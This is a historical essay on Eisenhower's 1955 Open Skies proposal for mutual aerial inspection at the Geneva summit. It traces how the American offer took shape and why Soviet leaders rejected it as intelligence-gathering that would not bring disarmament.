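# The 1955 Open Skies proposal and the Soviet fear that inspection meant espionage

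## What did Eisenhower offer at Geneva in 1955?

In his Open Skies proposal, made at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight D. Eisenhower offered that the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the first secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, dismissed the idea as espionage the same day, and the two governments never put it into effect. Their quarrel involved a problem that can arise in any arms agreement between rivals, because a state that lets its rival inspect it may also reveal its secrets.

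The Geneva conference brought together the heads of government of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. American and Soviet leaders had last met at Potsdam in 1945, when they were still allies. Wars in Greece, Indochina and Korea had followed over the next decade, as Mavris (2025) recounts for Swissinfo. By the summer of 1955 relations had eased somewhat, which Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, attributes to the long-delayed treaty on Austria that the powers completed in May.

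The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and whichever struck first might cripple the other before it could respond. During an American civil defense exercise in June, the organizers told Eisenhower that 53 major cities were destroyed or badly damaged and that their people were fleeing, as he recounted in *The President's News Conference* of 6 July 1955. Twelve days later, in his *Opening Statement at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he argued that everyone wanted to spend less on arms but nobody dared to for fear of attack. He suggested that the powers might begin with dependable ways to inspect each other's military establishments.

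The United States was much easier to observe from outside than the Soviet Union. Congress debated the American defense budget in public, and newspapers wrote about bases and aircraft factories. The Soviet government published little about its forces and kept foreigners out of much of the country. Eisenhower touched on this in his opening statement, when he said he feared a situation in which "whole peoples are isolated from the outside world." The Americans would therefore have learned much more from equal access than the Soviets would.

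A subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission, made up of the four Geneva powers and Canada, was already holding disarmament talks, but they had stalled over inspection. Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, contains the British delegate Anthony Nutting's account of the talks as of 13 June. The Western delegations wanted an international control organ with extensive rights, to which the Soviet delegate objected for weeks. On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted the Western figures for the size of armies and the Anglo-French timetable for banning nuclear weapons. Nutting welcomed this, but he could not tell whether Moscow would allow the control organ adequate powers, and he called that organ "the nub of the whole question." The underlying technical problem was that nobody knew how to find bombs, or the material for them, that a government might have hidden years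 before any inspector arrived.

Inspection is access that a state gives another state or an international body to observe its territory, facilities or records. Verification is the whole process of judging whether a state keeps an agreement, and inspection is one part of it. A later American disarmament program, *Freedom From War* (1961), set two tests for verification: that states carry out the reductions they have promised, and that they keep nothing beyond the permitted level. Ruling out hidden weapons is much harder than confirming reductions. An inspector can watch a crew cut up a bomber, but has to search a whole country to be sure that no other bomber is hidden there. Aerial inspection is photography from aircraft with the consent of the state flown over, which distinguishes it from covert overflight.

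### The session of 21 July

The leaders met in the Council Chamber of the Palais des Nations, the League of Nations' old headquarters, around a four-sided table with an open center. The State Department's *Delegation Record of the First Plenary Session of the Geneva Conference* (1955) shows that the foreign ministers were to meet in the mornings and the heads of government after lunch. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accompanied Eisenhower. Prime Minister Anthony Eden led the British delegation, and Prime Minister Edgar Faure led the French.

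Premier Nikolai Bulganin formally headed the Soviet delegation. Before the summit, Time's *The Chummy Commissar* listed the other members as Khrushchev, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko. Eisenhower remarked afterward that the Soviet Union now sent three or four figures to a conference instead of one, and that they conferred constantly.

Bulganin, whose turn it was to preside, opened the meeting at 3:35 p.m. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* gives the American account of what followed. Bulganin first proposed a treaty in which the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Treaty, the Soviet alliance, would promise not to use force against each other. After some argument over procedure, the leaders sent the proposal to their foreign ministers. Bulganin then invoked his privilege as chair and turned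 to disarmament.

He complained that the Western governments had still not given their views on the Soviet plan of 10 May. He wanted the conference to record the agreed ceilings of between one million and one and a half million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Other countries would be limited to 150,000 to 200,000. Nuclear weapons would be banned in stages, and until the ban was complete the four powers could promise not to use them first. He called for effective international controls, but he tied them to the reductions and the ban. According to a US government chronology in the online collection of the advocacy group ICAAD, he also repeated the Soviet proposal that day for ground control posts at ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields.

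Speaking partly from a text and partly off the cuff, Eisenhower recalled that the United States had disarmed quickly after 1945 and had come to think it had gone too far. He said an arms agreement was sound only if inspection and reporting covered every part of it. But he admitted that American scientists had found no way to make certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and no accounting method that would reveal what a state truly spent on arms. He thought many earlier disarmament proposals promised more than inspectors could check.

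Eisenhower then addressed the Soviet delegates. He said both countries had enough of "this new and terrible weapon" to create a risk of surprise attack, and he proposed that they begin an arrangement between themselves immediately. They would give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end." Each would also provide the other with facilities for aerial photography, "where you can make all the pictures you choose," and let the other take the pictures home to study. Eisenhower's published *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) differs slightly from the delegation's record, for example by using "fears" of surprise attack in place of "risks," but the terms are the same.

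A thunderstorm put out the lights at 4:42 p.m., just as Eisenhower finished. He said he hadn't known he would do that, and the room laughed.

### The terms

The offer was only a few sentences long, and much of its meaning has to come from what American officials said over the following weeks. The "blueprint" Eisenhower offered was the layout of forces and bases, not engineering drawings. At *The President's News Conference* of 27 July 1955, a reporter asked him whether he would let Soviet aircraft photograph atomic energy installations. He left the details to technicians, but said that the layout of military establishments should be complete and that this "would not necessarily involve your manufacturing and production plants." Three weeks earlier he had wondered aloud whether Americans were ready to open every one of their own factories.

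American negotiators defined the word more fully on 30 August, in an outline plan submitted to the UN subcommittee. As Boulden describes it, each side would report the identity, strength, command structure and location of its major land, sea and air forces, including reserves and paramilitary units, and would provide a complete list of military plants and installations with their locations. The plan therefore covered factories, but only where they were. The two governments would exchange the same kinds of information simultaneously, so that neither would be exposed before the other, and observers could spot-check the reports immediately.

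Eisenhower proposed almost unlimited aerial photography. He told reporters on 27 July that he would keep prohibited areas to a minimum and let the aircraft fly over any part of either country. He thought nothing less would convince the other side that no attack was being prepared out of sight. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People on the Geneva Conference* (1955), he spoke of "unarmed peaceful planes." Under the August plan, each country would use its own aircraft and cameras, a representative of the host country would be on board every flight, and the planes would enter and leave at designated points. The host could therefore see where the visitors went but had no control over what they learned from the film.

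The proposal would not have limited any weapons, and in July 1955 there was no arms agreement for the flights to verify. The flights could give warning of a large attack, since a country preparing one would probably have to move aircraft, troops and supplies that a camera might catch. Eisenhower openly told the conference that his proposal would be "but a beginning," and that it would make a fuller system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. He asked the four governments to have their delegates in the subcommittee give priority to studying inspection and test methods of it step by step. He said the United States was ready to join in that work "and when that system is proved, then to reduce armaments with all others," but only as far as the system could give assured results. At *The President's News Conference* of 4 August 1955, he again called the offer "just a mere beginning" and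 said he would gladly adopt the Soviet inspection scheme alongside his own.

Under Eisenhower's proposal, the two countries would first exchange plans and allow flights, then test the inspection methods, and reduce arms once the methods worked. Eisenhower gave no date or figure for the reductions and did not say who would decide that a system had been proved. A Soviet reader could fairly conclude that his country would open itself at the start and might wait a long time for any reduction in the American arsenal.

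The offer also had gaps. The August list covered units and places, but not the design of warheads or bombers. The plan applied only to the United States and the Soviet Union, and not to their allies, although Britain already had the atomic bomb, as Eden reminded the conference that afternoon. It therefore left out American bases abroad and Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. The bases mattered a good deal because some of the American aircraft within easiest reach of Soviet cities were stationed there, and Soviet photographs of the United States would not have shown them. Bulganin raised the omission in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September. According to the ICAAD chronology, the United States proposed on 7 October to extend aerial inspection to other countries, including its bases there.

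### The replies at the table

Faure, who spoke next, thought that if the peoples of the world could have heard the president, they would have agreed that 21 July marked a new course on disarmament. His own plan relied more on budgets than on aerial photography. The State Department's *Proposal of the French Delegation* would have governments declare their military budgets each year to an international secretariat, agree to cut them, and pay some or all of the savings into a fund for poorer countries. Faure thought this would automatically penalize cheating, because a state that secretly kept its army would still have to pay into the fund. But Eisenhower had just told the conference that he knew of no accounting method that would establish the true figures.

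Eden said that the president's sincerity had moved him deeply and that the exchange, if the two powers adopted it, would make a striking contribution to confidence. He backed the principle that any disarmament plan needed adequate inspection. He also proposed a smaller step, in which teams appointed by the military commanders would jointly inspect the forces facing each other in Europe, within an agreed depth on either side of the dividing line. This would give the powers some practice at inspection and cover an area that Eisenhower's offer had left out.

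Bulganin's reply, in the State Department record, was brief and procedural. He said the conference had heard frank statements that would no doubt be important for reaching solutions, and that perhaps the foreign ministers could draft an agreed recommendation to the United Nations. Eisenhower wrote in a memoir, quoted by Boulden, that Bulganin found real merit in the proposal and promised it complete and sympathetic study. The State Department record is a condensed telegram, so Bulganin may well have said something of the kind. His reply did not commit him to anything, and Khrushchev disowned it later that day.

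Eisenhower did not get the priority for inspection that he had asked for. The State Department's *Directive of the Heads of Government of the Four Powers*, which the leaders approved on 23 July, told their delegates in the subcommittee to "take account" of all four leaders' views and proposals, and to meet again in New York on 29 August. Four days before that meeting, Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, called in two Soviet diplomats. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), he told them that Washington still expected inspection to come first, and that until it had been studied further the United States would treat its earlier disarmament positions as "reserved and inactive," neither withdrawing nor reaffirming them. For the time being, the United States therefore had no firm figures for the reductions that were supposed to follow a proven inspection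 system.

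## Why did the United States make the offer?

The idea of trying out inspection before limiting any weapons came from a group of experts who met at the Quantico marine base in Virginia in June 1955. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, brought them together to think of proposals for the summit. The economic historian Walt Rostow chaired the group, which appears in the State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco* as the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel.

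According to Boulden, who draws on Rostow's later book, the panel thought that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose much of its lead within five years. It thought Washington should seek an agreement if the Soviet leaders were serious about disarming, and otherwise spend heavily to stay ahead. The panel wanted to find out whether they were serious by proposing inspection, since an arms agreement would be worth little if the Americans couldn't learn what the Soviet military was doing.

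Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested aerial inspection, an idea he had heard discussed at an arms control session in Cambridge. The panel's report of 10 June recommended two agreements. Under the first, the two countries would inspect each other's installations and weapons without yet limiting them, and would use what they learned to design a system of control. The second would let any country's aircraft fly over any other country for peaceful purposes after registering at control points. Eisenhower's offer at Geneva combined the purpose of the first agreement with the use of aircraft from the second, but left out the general right of flight.

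The proposal was a flawed test of Soviet intentions. A government might refuse inspectors because it meant to cheat or attack, but it might also refuse because it was weak and wanted to hide that from a stronger rival. The panel would have read either refusal as a reason for the United States to arm faster.

Two officials who reviewed the panel's papers that month disliked them for other reasons. Charles Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, thought the experts were unwilling to make any concession. He considered it beneath a president "to make proposals which we know the enemy will reject," and expected such proposals to divide the allies. He also doubted the "position of strength" from which the panel wanted to negotiate, because forecasts in its own papers put the Soviet Union ahead by 1960. He thought inspection and overflight were too technical to win over public opinion.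 He was wrong about this, at least at first. On the day of the speech, the French foreign minister told Dulles that he had ordered the biggest possible press coverage of it.

Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, attacked the panel's premises one by one. He called it illusory to think that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength, given the size of the Soviet, Chinese and satellite forces. He thought that dwelling on the horror of nuclear war paralyzed American thinking. The panel had called trust essential to arms control, and he replied that Korea, Indochina and a string of broken treaties showed that Communists could not be trusted. This was a better argument against the panel's wording than against its proposal, because governments that trust each other have little need of inspectors. Corso did not discuss aerial inspection.

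### From Quantico to the villa

In late May, Stassen proposed a more ambitious plan, under which governments would disclose all their armaments, freeze them at existing levels, stop making and testing nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors with unrestricted rights (Condit, 1992, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956*). He assumed that nobody could find every hidden bomb, and that without a freeze the Soviet Union would become able to destroy the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected to several of his assumptions, including that the Soviet Union would accept military inferiority.

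The National Security Council discussed a revised version on 30 June. Dulles supported it, partly because it would freeze American atomic superiority. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson said that the United Nations inspection system in Korea had not impressed him. Admiral Arthur Radford, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs was the most senior American officer, said that effective inspection would mean, in Condit's paraphrase, "vast policing and spying systems on both sides." Three weeks later, Khrushchev similarly called Open Skies espionage. Eisenhower put off a decision and told Stassen to study inspection further. Aerial photography could avoid part of the difficulty because it did not depend on detailed inspection on the ground.

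Rockefeller had trouble persuading Dulles to accept the idea. On 12 July he brought Dulles a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva." Dulles glanced through it and noted, in a memorandum published by the State Department, that many of its proposals departed from the department's policy. He told Rockefeller he doubted that the president should get such advice from outside the department, since the secretary of state was supposed to be his principal adviser on foreign affairs. Rockefeller offered to give up his job if it gave him no real role. He also presented the aerial plan to Eisenhower in person that month, as Boulden recounts. Dulles hesitated because he worried that the United States might propose something for its immediate effect and regret it later.

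Rockefeller then waited in Paris with some of his staff, in case the proposal came up at Geneva. On 18 and 19 July he discussed it in Paris with Stassen, Radford, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Anderson and Assistant Secretary Gordon Gray. The group sent a telegram to Geneva on the 19th, and Rockefeller and Stassen went there the next morning.

Eisenhower may have largely made up his mind by then. At 8:30 that morning, before the two men had landed, he had breakfast with Eden and Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary. He told them he would be willing to agree to mutual overflights of the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955).

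The decisive meeting took place at 6 p.m. in the president's villa. The State Department's *July 20, 1955* quotes a recollection of it by Livingston Merchant, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs. Eisenhower and Dulles met with Stassen, Rockefeller, Radford, Anderson and General Alfred Gruenther, the NATO commander in Europe, who had all come from Paris. Merchant remembered that they discussed the proposal at length but that nobody argued against it. They mostly debated whether Eisenhower should present it on its own or as part of a general statement on disarmament. Dulles had come to support the proposal by then because, according to Boulden, it had the potential for "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States.

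Very few other people knew. Nobody formally consulted the Joint Chiefs as a body before the speech, although their chairman had been in both meetings, and Wilson did not ask them to work on the plan until 29 July. The allies had little warning either. In his *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), Dulles reported after the session that the proposal had taken the British and French "unawares." That was probably true of the French, but Eden and Macmillan had heard the idea over breakfast the day before. They may have heard it only as a passing remark, rather than as something Eisenhower would announce the next afternoon.

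### What each side would have learned

At the same breakfast Eisenhower explained why he thought the offer was safe. He said there was no Iron Curtain on the American side, so the Russians already knew exactly what and where American installations were. He cited the Smyth report, the government's official account of the atomic bomb project, published in 1945. It contained a plan of Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, which he called "a perfect bomber's map." Dulles wondered whether overflights might cause difficulty during war games. Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Russians watch them.

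An exchange on identical terms can benefit one side much more than the other, because each gains only what it didn't already know. Suppose, to take invented figures, that Soviet planners knew the locations of 90 of every 100 American bases, and American planners knew 30 of every 100 Soviet ones. If both governments handed over complete lists, the Soviets would learn the locations of 10 more bases per 100, and the Americans 70 more. Aerial photographs would widen the gap, since the Americans had few recent pictures of the Soviet interior, while anyone could buy American newspapers and maps.

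Eisenhower saw this as a reason for the United States to make the offer, but it was equally a reason for the Soviet Union to decline. If the Russians already knew what they would see, the flights could do little to reassure them. And if the plan of a single plant could guide a bomber to its target, the United States was asking the Soviet Union for the same kind of information about the whole country.

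Still, he overstated how little the United States had to reveal. A Soviet reader could learn from a newspaper where a bomber base was, but not how many bombers were on the runway that morning, which is what a government worried about surprise attack most wants to know. The Joint Chiefs clearly thought they had things to protect. Under their plan of 19 October, described by Condit, the exchange of information would start with the least sensitive matters and end with the most sensitive, and ground observers would have to stay outside nuclear weapons storage sites. When Stassen later suggested a small test area, the chiefs were willing to let aircraft photograph all of it, but wanted to keep ground inspectors out of anything connected with research, air defense, missiles, or nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

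### The National Security Council on 28 July

A week after the speech, Eisenhower and Dulles reported on Geneva to the council. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles argued that no state would begin a nuclear war unless it was certain that the other side could not destroy it in return. The president's plan, he said, could prevent such a war by making surprise attack impossible. Presumably he meant that an attacker could escape retaliation only by catching the other side's bombers on the ground, and that with enough warning the bombers would already be in the air.

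Senator William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, feared that the Soviets might use the inspection flights for a surprise attack, with hundreds of planes dropping nuclear bombs on the United States at the same moment. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few planes. That reduced the danger but didn't remove it, since a few planes with hydrogen bombs could destroy several cities. The Americans addressed the objection more directly in the plan they submitted in August, which put a representative of the host country on every flight.

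Stassen interrupted to say that the government should make clear it was not offering to exchange nuclear weapons designs. Eisenhower replied that of course it was not, because the purpose was to end the possibility of massive surprise attack. A warning system needs to show where bombers are and whether they are moving, not how their bombs are designed. The two men thus limited the offer to what an inspector needed to know, which excluded the secrets in which the United States was furthest ahead.

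Wilson thought the plan would reduce fear because states would know where a potential enemy's forces were. He did not mention that the same knowledge would show each side where to aim. Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the proposal "as if it were a propaganda stunt." He wanted to send Moscow a note with more details and hold off for at least a month on criticizing the Soviets for not accepting. Eisenhower said they should keep pushing the plan, even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals too.

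### Sincerity, propaganda and intelligence

Dulles's advice to the council is good evidence against Khrushchev's claim that the offer was propaganda, because Dulles gave it in a top secret meeting, where he had no need to pretend. Eisenhower told the same meeting that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye the day after the speech and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Eisenhower believed that some of the Soviet delegates had taken it seriously. He would probably not have kept arguing for it in private, or offered to accept the Soviet ground control posts in return, if he had expected and wanted a refusal.

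Some of his advisers, though, saw an advantage in the offer whatever Moscow replied. Macmillan had warned at the breakfast that the Russians would make headway in world opinion with their simple slogan "Ban the Bomb," and those present agreed that the best answer was to expose the weakness of Soviet inspection proposals. Dulles told the council with some satisfaction that the American delegation had kept the ban out of the final directive without the public noticing. Offering to open the whole United States to Soviet cameras gave Washington a better subject to discuss than the ban. The publisher's description of *Open Skies* (1982), by Rostow, whose own panel had put the proposal forward, calls it a "stunning, if transient, psychological and political victory." *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, written for Air & Space Forces Magazine while the offer still stood, was less impressed. It thought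 the publicity had committed the United States so deeply that the Soviets had gained a bargaining asset.

Eisenhower's fear of surprise attack was real and predated the summit. *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) quotes a biographer who said American leaders of that generation had "Pearl Harbor burned into their souls." In 1954 Eisenhower had asked scientists to study the danger of surprise attack and approved a new center whose only task was to watch for signs of one. But he did not put inspection first at Geneva. He admitted to the council that the Americans had wanted a special directive telling the United Nations to concentrate on inspection. They gave it up because the Soviets objected and they wanted wording that linked German reunification to European security.

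Eisenhower's government also never settled what would follow the first step. In November, Stassen suggested including modest cuts in conventional forces to answer the Soviet complaint that Open Skies might speed up the arms race. The Joint Chiefs objected that the president had promised reductions only after inspectors had shown that the system worked, and Wilson supported them. No one had worked out beforehand how much inspection the offer would require if both sides carried it through. Eisenhower had told Khrushchev that the Soviet ground posts would need too many inspectors. The chiefs' October plan, which extended Open Skies into a comprehensive system, required 35,738 military personnel on the ground, plus four Air Force wings and four Navy squadrons. In December, Stassen told the council that the 20,000 or more inspectors in his own version would be virtual hostages of the Soviet Union.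 The figure surprised Eisenhower, who doubted that the United States could seriously propose it. By January 1956 the chiefs had told their staff to plan for no more than 1,000. The offer looks more hurried than cynical, made by people who had thought hard about the speech but much less about what would happen if Khrushchev accepted.

The intelligence motive is the hardest to separate from the others. Hall describes how little the Americans knew about Soviet forces, and how their intelligence officers had to search captured German documents for information about the country. Condit reports that when Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs on 29 July to work out the details, he told them to keep in mind both protecting the United States from surprise attack and the possibility of obtaining other information of "great intelligence value." His request shows that the Defense Department hoped to learn more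 than the stated purpose required. But it came eight days after the speech, so it is weaker evidence of why Eisenhower made the offer. Eisenhower was also already having the U-2 spy plane built, so he did not depend on Soviet consent for photographs.

Even without Wilson's second aim, the flights would have gathered a great deal of intelligence. To see whether the Soviet Union was preparing an attack, the Americans would have needed to find its bombers, learn each base's normal activity, and photograph the bases repeatedly. An air force planning to bomb those bases would want much the same pictures. The Soviet general staff could therefore sincerely regard the flights as reconnaissance for a surprise attack, even if Eisenhower was honest in saying that he wanted only to prevent one.

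Boulden accepts both motives. She writes that the Americans wanted to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and, if it agreed, to reduce the secrecy around its military activities. Marquardt, in a book on American efforts to promote openness between states, is more critical. He argues that the United States routinely uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, which adds to the tension that transparency is supposed to reduce. The Quantico panel fits this description well, since it proposed inspection as a test of the Soviet Union, with an American arms buildup to follow if the Soviets failed. Eisenhower fits it less well, because he offered to submit to the same flights and to the Soviet ground posts too. This was easier for him to offer because he believed that the Russians had already seen most of what there was to see.

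## What reasons did Soviet leaders give for refusing?

By the time Eisenhower spoke, the Soviet government had been objecting to foreign inspectors for nearly ten years. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. A new world authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and its inspectors could search any country for secret atomic plants. No government could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working. Five days later Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence, in which states would ban the bomb, destroy all existing bombs within three months, and work out controls separately.

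Moscow complained that the authority Baruch proposed would override national sovereignty, and that without a veto a Western majority could outvote it. The order of the steps mattered at least as much, because the Soviet Union had no bomb and would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States kept its arsenal. A decade later, NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956) described the Soviet view that controls must not infringe on national sovereignty as long and firmly held, and noted that Moscow had offered no detailed plan for nuclear control since June 1947.

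The dispute over the order of the steps continued in the subcommittee talks of early 1955. The Western delegations wanted inspectors in position before each stage of disarmament began, and no new stage until the inspectors had reported on the previous one. The Soviet delegation wanted inspectors to arrive as each stage began, and each stage to last a fixed six to twelve months. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) reports that Soviet writers called the Western demand a residue of the Baruch Plan.

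In its plan of 10 May 1955, the Soviet government also argued that states distrusted each other too much to let foreigners into the factories and other facilities on which their security depended. It said an agreement that nominally allowed such access "would create a false sense of security," because a government could still make atomic and hydrogen bombs where no inspector would find them. The next day, Bulganin told the Warsaw Pact conference that it was possible to have controllers but not to exert control.

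At Geneva, Eisenhower conceded much the same about hidden bombs. But the Soviet plan also called for complete nuclear disarmament, which the Soviet government itself said nobody could verify. Clemens and Griffiths call this an inner contradiction. Moscow tried to get around it by asking the powers to settle their main political disputes, so that inspection would become either acceptable or unnecessary. In the meantime it proposed the ground control posts. Inspectors would have only these posts in the first stage of reductions and wider access in the second. Inspectors at a railway junction could see whether tanks were passing through, but not whether there was a bomb factory a hundred kilometers away.

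Western negotiators were still pleasantly surprised by how much else Moscow had accepted. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said "the whole thing looks too good to be true."

### The buffet on 21 July

After the session at which Eisenhower made his offer, he explained it to Khrushchev and Molotov at the buffet in the Palais des Nations. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, who was present and drafted the record, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative." Khrushchev, who was polite and very frank, said the flights would help neither disarmament nor security and would merely let the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He said he was sure Eisenhower was sincere, but he could not share Bulganin's optimism about the day's meeting.

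Zhukov then joined the group and said that as a military man he agreed with Khrushchev. Eisenhower said he wanted one concrete first step that would reassure people about surprise attack. Khrushchev replied that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments. He said the president's proposal would leave them as they were and even allowed for a possible increase.

Eisenhower tried once more with Zhukov, saying that during the war Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev answered that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that in peacetime the same knowledge would give reassurance. His example was unfortunate because it reminded two men who had been through the war with Germany that commanders use such photographs to plan attacks.

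Khrushchev played down how much the flights would reveal, but confirming partial intelligence can be very valuable. An air force that has heard of a bomber base near a town, for example, can do little about it until it knows where the runways are. Khrushchev also spoke as if both intelligence services would gain equally, although the Americans had far more left to learn. He had good reason not to mention this imbalance, since doing so would have told Eisenhower how well Soviet secrecy was working.

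Eisenhower remembered the conversation rather differently at a National Security Council meeting a week later, on 28 July. According to the State Department record, he said Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and primarily a propaganda move, and had asked him to accept the Soviet plan of 10 May. Eisenhower offered to accept that plan if the Soviets would accept his, but Khrushchev gave no answer and "ran out." The next day Khrushchev told a group that included Eisenhower that at any conference some people always made proposals they knew others would reject, just to gain a propaganda advantage. When Eisenhower dared him to accept the offer, Khrushchev said he had been speaking generally and had not meant the president or his proposal.

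Bohlen recorded no charge of propaganda at the buffet, and the council's record of Eisenhower's report contains nothing about intelligence services. Khrushchev could easily have made both complaints in one conversation. Bohlen is probably the better witness to Khrushchev's main argument, because he was writing a record for the delegation, while Eisenhower was telling colleagues a story a week later. Khrushchev also backed away from the propaganda charge as soon as Eisenhower challenged him, but he kept to the intelligence argument throughout the buffet conversation, even after Eisenhower had answered it.

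The phrase "espionage plot," which popular histories often say Khrushchev used to describe Open Skies, is not in Bohlen's memorandum or the record of Eisenhower's report to the council, and it cannot be traced to any account made at the time. The most likely source is Eisenhower's 1963 memoir *Mandate for Change*, which State Department editors cite for his version of the buffet conversation. If so, the phrase is Eisenhower's wording, years later, of something he heard in translation. Bohlen recorded a milder remark, in which Khrushchev spoke of intelligence that both sides would collect rather than a plot by one side against the other.

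### Bulganin's letters

Bulganin sent Eisenhower the formal Soviet reply on 19 September, and the news agency TASS released it a few days later. Scînteia Tineretului (1955), the Romanian Communist youth newspaper, printed the text on 25 September. Bulganin complained that the American delegate in the subcommittee had set aside force reductions and the nuclear ban to talk about blueprints and photographs, as if disarmament involved nothing else.

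Bulganin treated the two halves of Eisenhower's offer separately. He did not object in principle to exchanging military information, and thought it would be necessary at a certain stage. But he wanted all states, not only the United States and the Soviet Union, to report their nuclear and conventional arms to an international control organ. In his view, the reports would matter only once governments had agreed to reduce their armaments and move toward a ban on atomic weapons. Eisenhower had wanted the two countries to begin immediately, but Bulganin's conditions would have made the exchange wait for a treaty that the powers had been unable to conclude.

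Bulganin's objection to aerial photography focused on the forces in other countries that the flights would miss. American forces were stationed in Britain, West Germany, Italy, France, Spain, North Africa, Greece, Turkey, Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines and elsewhere, he wrote, and the forces of many other states were under a joint command with them. The Soviet Union also had allies. Photography would have to cover all the forces and installations in these countries, he argued, and he asked whether their governments would let foreign aircraft photograph their sovereign territory. He concluded that aerial photography was not the issue on which the powers could make progress.

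The criticism was fair, but it does not explain the refusal. If the flights covered too little, the two sides could have extended them, as the United States proposed on 7 October, but Molotov repeated the complaint on 10 November. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1956), dated 1 March, Eisenhower again said he expected inspection to cover both countries' forces abroad. This depended on the other nations concerned agreeing, so Moscow could still doubt that it would happen, but the Soviet government made no attempt to find out.

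Bulganin also wrote that the flights might do harm. If the two countries photographed each other while the arms race continued, people might become less vigilant about a danger of war that still existed. The Soviet government had argued on 10 May that factory inspectors could create a false sense of security, and it now applied the same argument to aerial photography.

Bulganin's case against the flights did not mention espionage. He wrote that he had no doubt Eisenhower wanted to assure each country that the other would not attack it. Bulganin was writing for the public as well as for the president, which may explain the omission. Clemens and Griffiths found that Soviet propaganda in these months tried to encourage moderates in and around Western governments. The Soviet press hardly attacked the United States for placing its earlier disarmament positions in reserve, although it could easily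 have done so. An accusation of spying would have undermined this effort, and readers might have asked what the Soviet Union had to hide.

On 23 January 1956 Bulganin proposed a treaty of friendship between the Soviet Union and the United States, and Eisenhower replied that he wanted deeds instead of words. Bulganin answered on 1 February. He again declined aerial inspection, and argued for a security pact, either with the United States alone or with all of Europe. As examples of deeds, he cited the Austrian treaty, the closing of the Soviet base at Porkkala in Finland, and cuts in Soviet troops and military spending. Foreigners could confirm that the base had closed, but they had to take his word for most of the rest.

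### Molotov and the concluding stage

Molotov gave the most complete Soviet case against Open Skies on 10 November 1955, when the foreign ministers of the four powers met in Geneva. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* summarizes his speech. He said the flights would be enormously expensive and would not guarantee against surprise attack because they did not include ground control posts, although Eisenhower had been offering since July to accept the posts too. He also said the flights would increase tension by giving a foreign state military information that it might use for a surprise attack. Khrushchev had made only the first part of this last argument at the buffet, when he said that intelligence services would benefit.

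Dulles reported to Eisenhower that Molotov had called the president well-intentioned but thought his plan would reveal so much that it would frighten people instead of reassuring them. But Molotov also said the Soviet Union would regard aerial photography favorably as one form of control at the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. Dulles saw some value in this because the Soviets had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms.

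Soviet leaders considered aerial photographs too dangerous to allow in 1955 but acceptable once disarmament was nearly complete. This position is consistent if Molotov meant what he said about surprise attack. A photograph of an airfield is dangerous when another country has bombers that can reach it. The same photograph can do much less harm once both countries have scrapped most of their bombers and all their nuclear weapons. A state that reasons this way will admit inspectors only as the weapons aimed at it disappear.

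The Soviet Union also had a bargaining reason to refuse. A country can stop reducing its army if the other side breaks its word, but if the Soviets had allowed the flights first and the talks on reductions had then failed, the Americans would have kept the photographs. This was a real possibility because there was no timetable for reductions.

Macmillan replied that it was misleading for the Soviet Union to admit that a state could evade nuclear controls and still call for total abolition. A small amount of cheating might not matter with conventional weapons, but it would be decisive with nuclear weapons. For example, if two countries with 1,000 bombs each agreed to destroy them all and one secretly kept 20, those 20 could let it dictate terms to the other, even though they would have added little to its power when both had 1,000. Disarming first would therefore have been as risky for the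 United States as opening up first was for the Soviet Union, and each government was asking the other to take the greater risk at the beginning.

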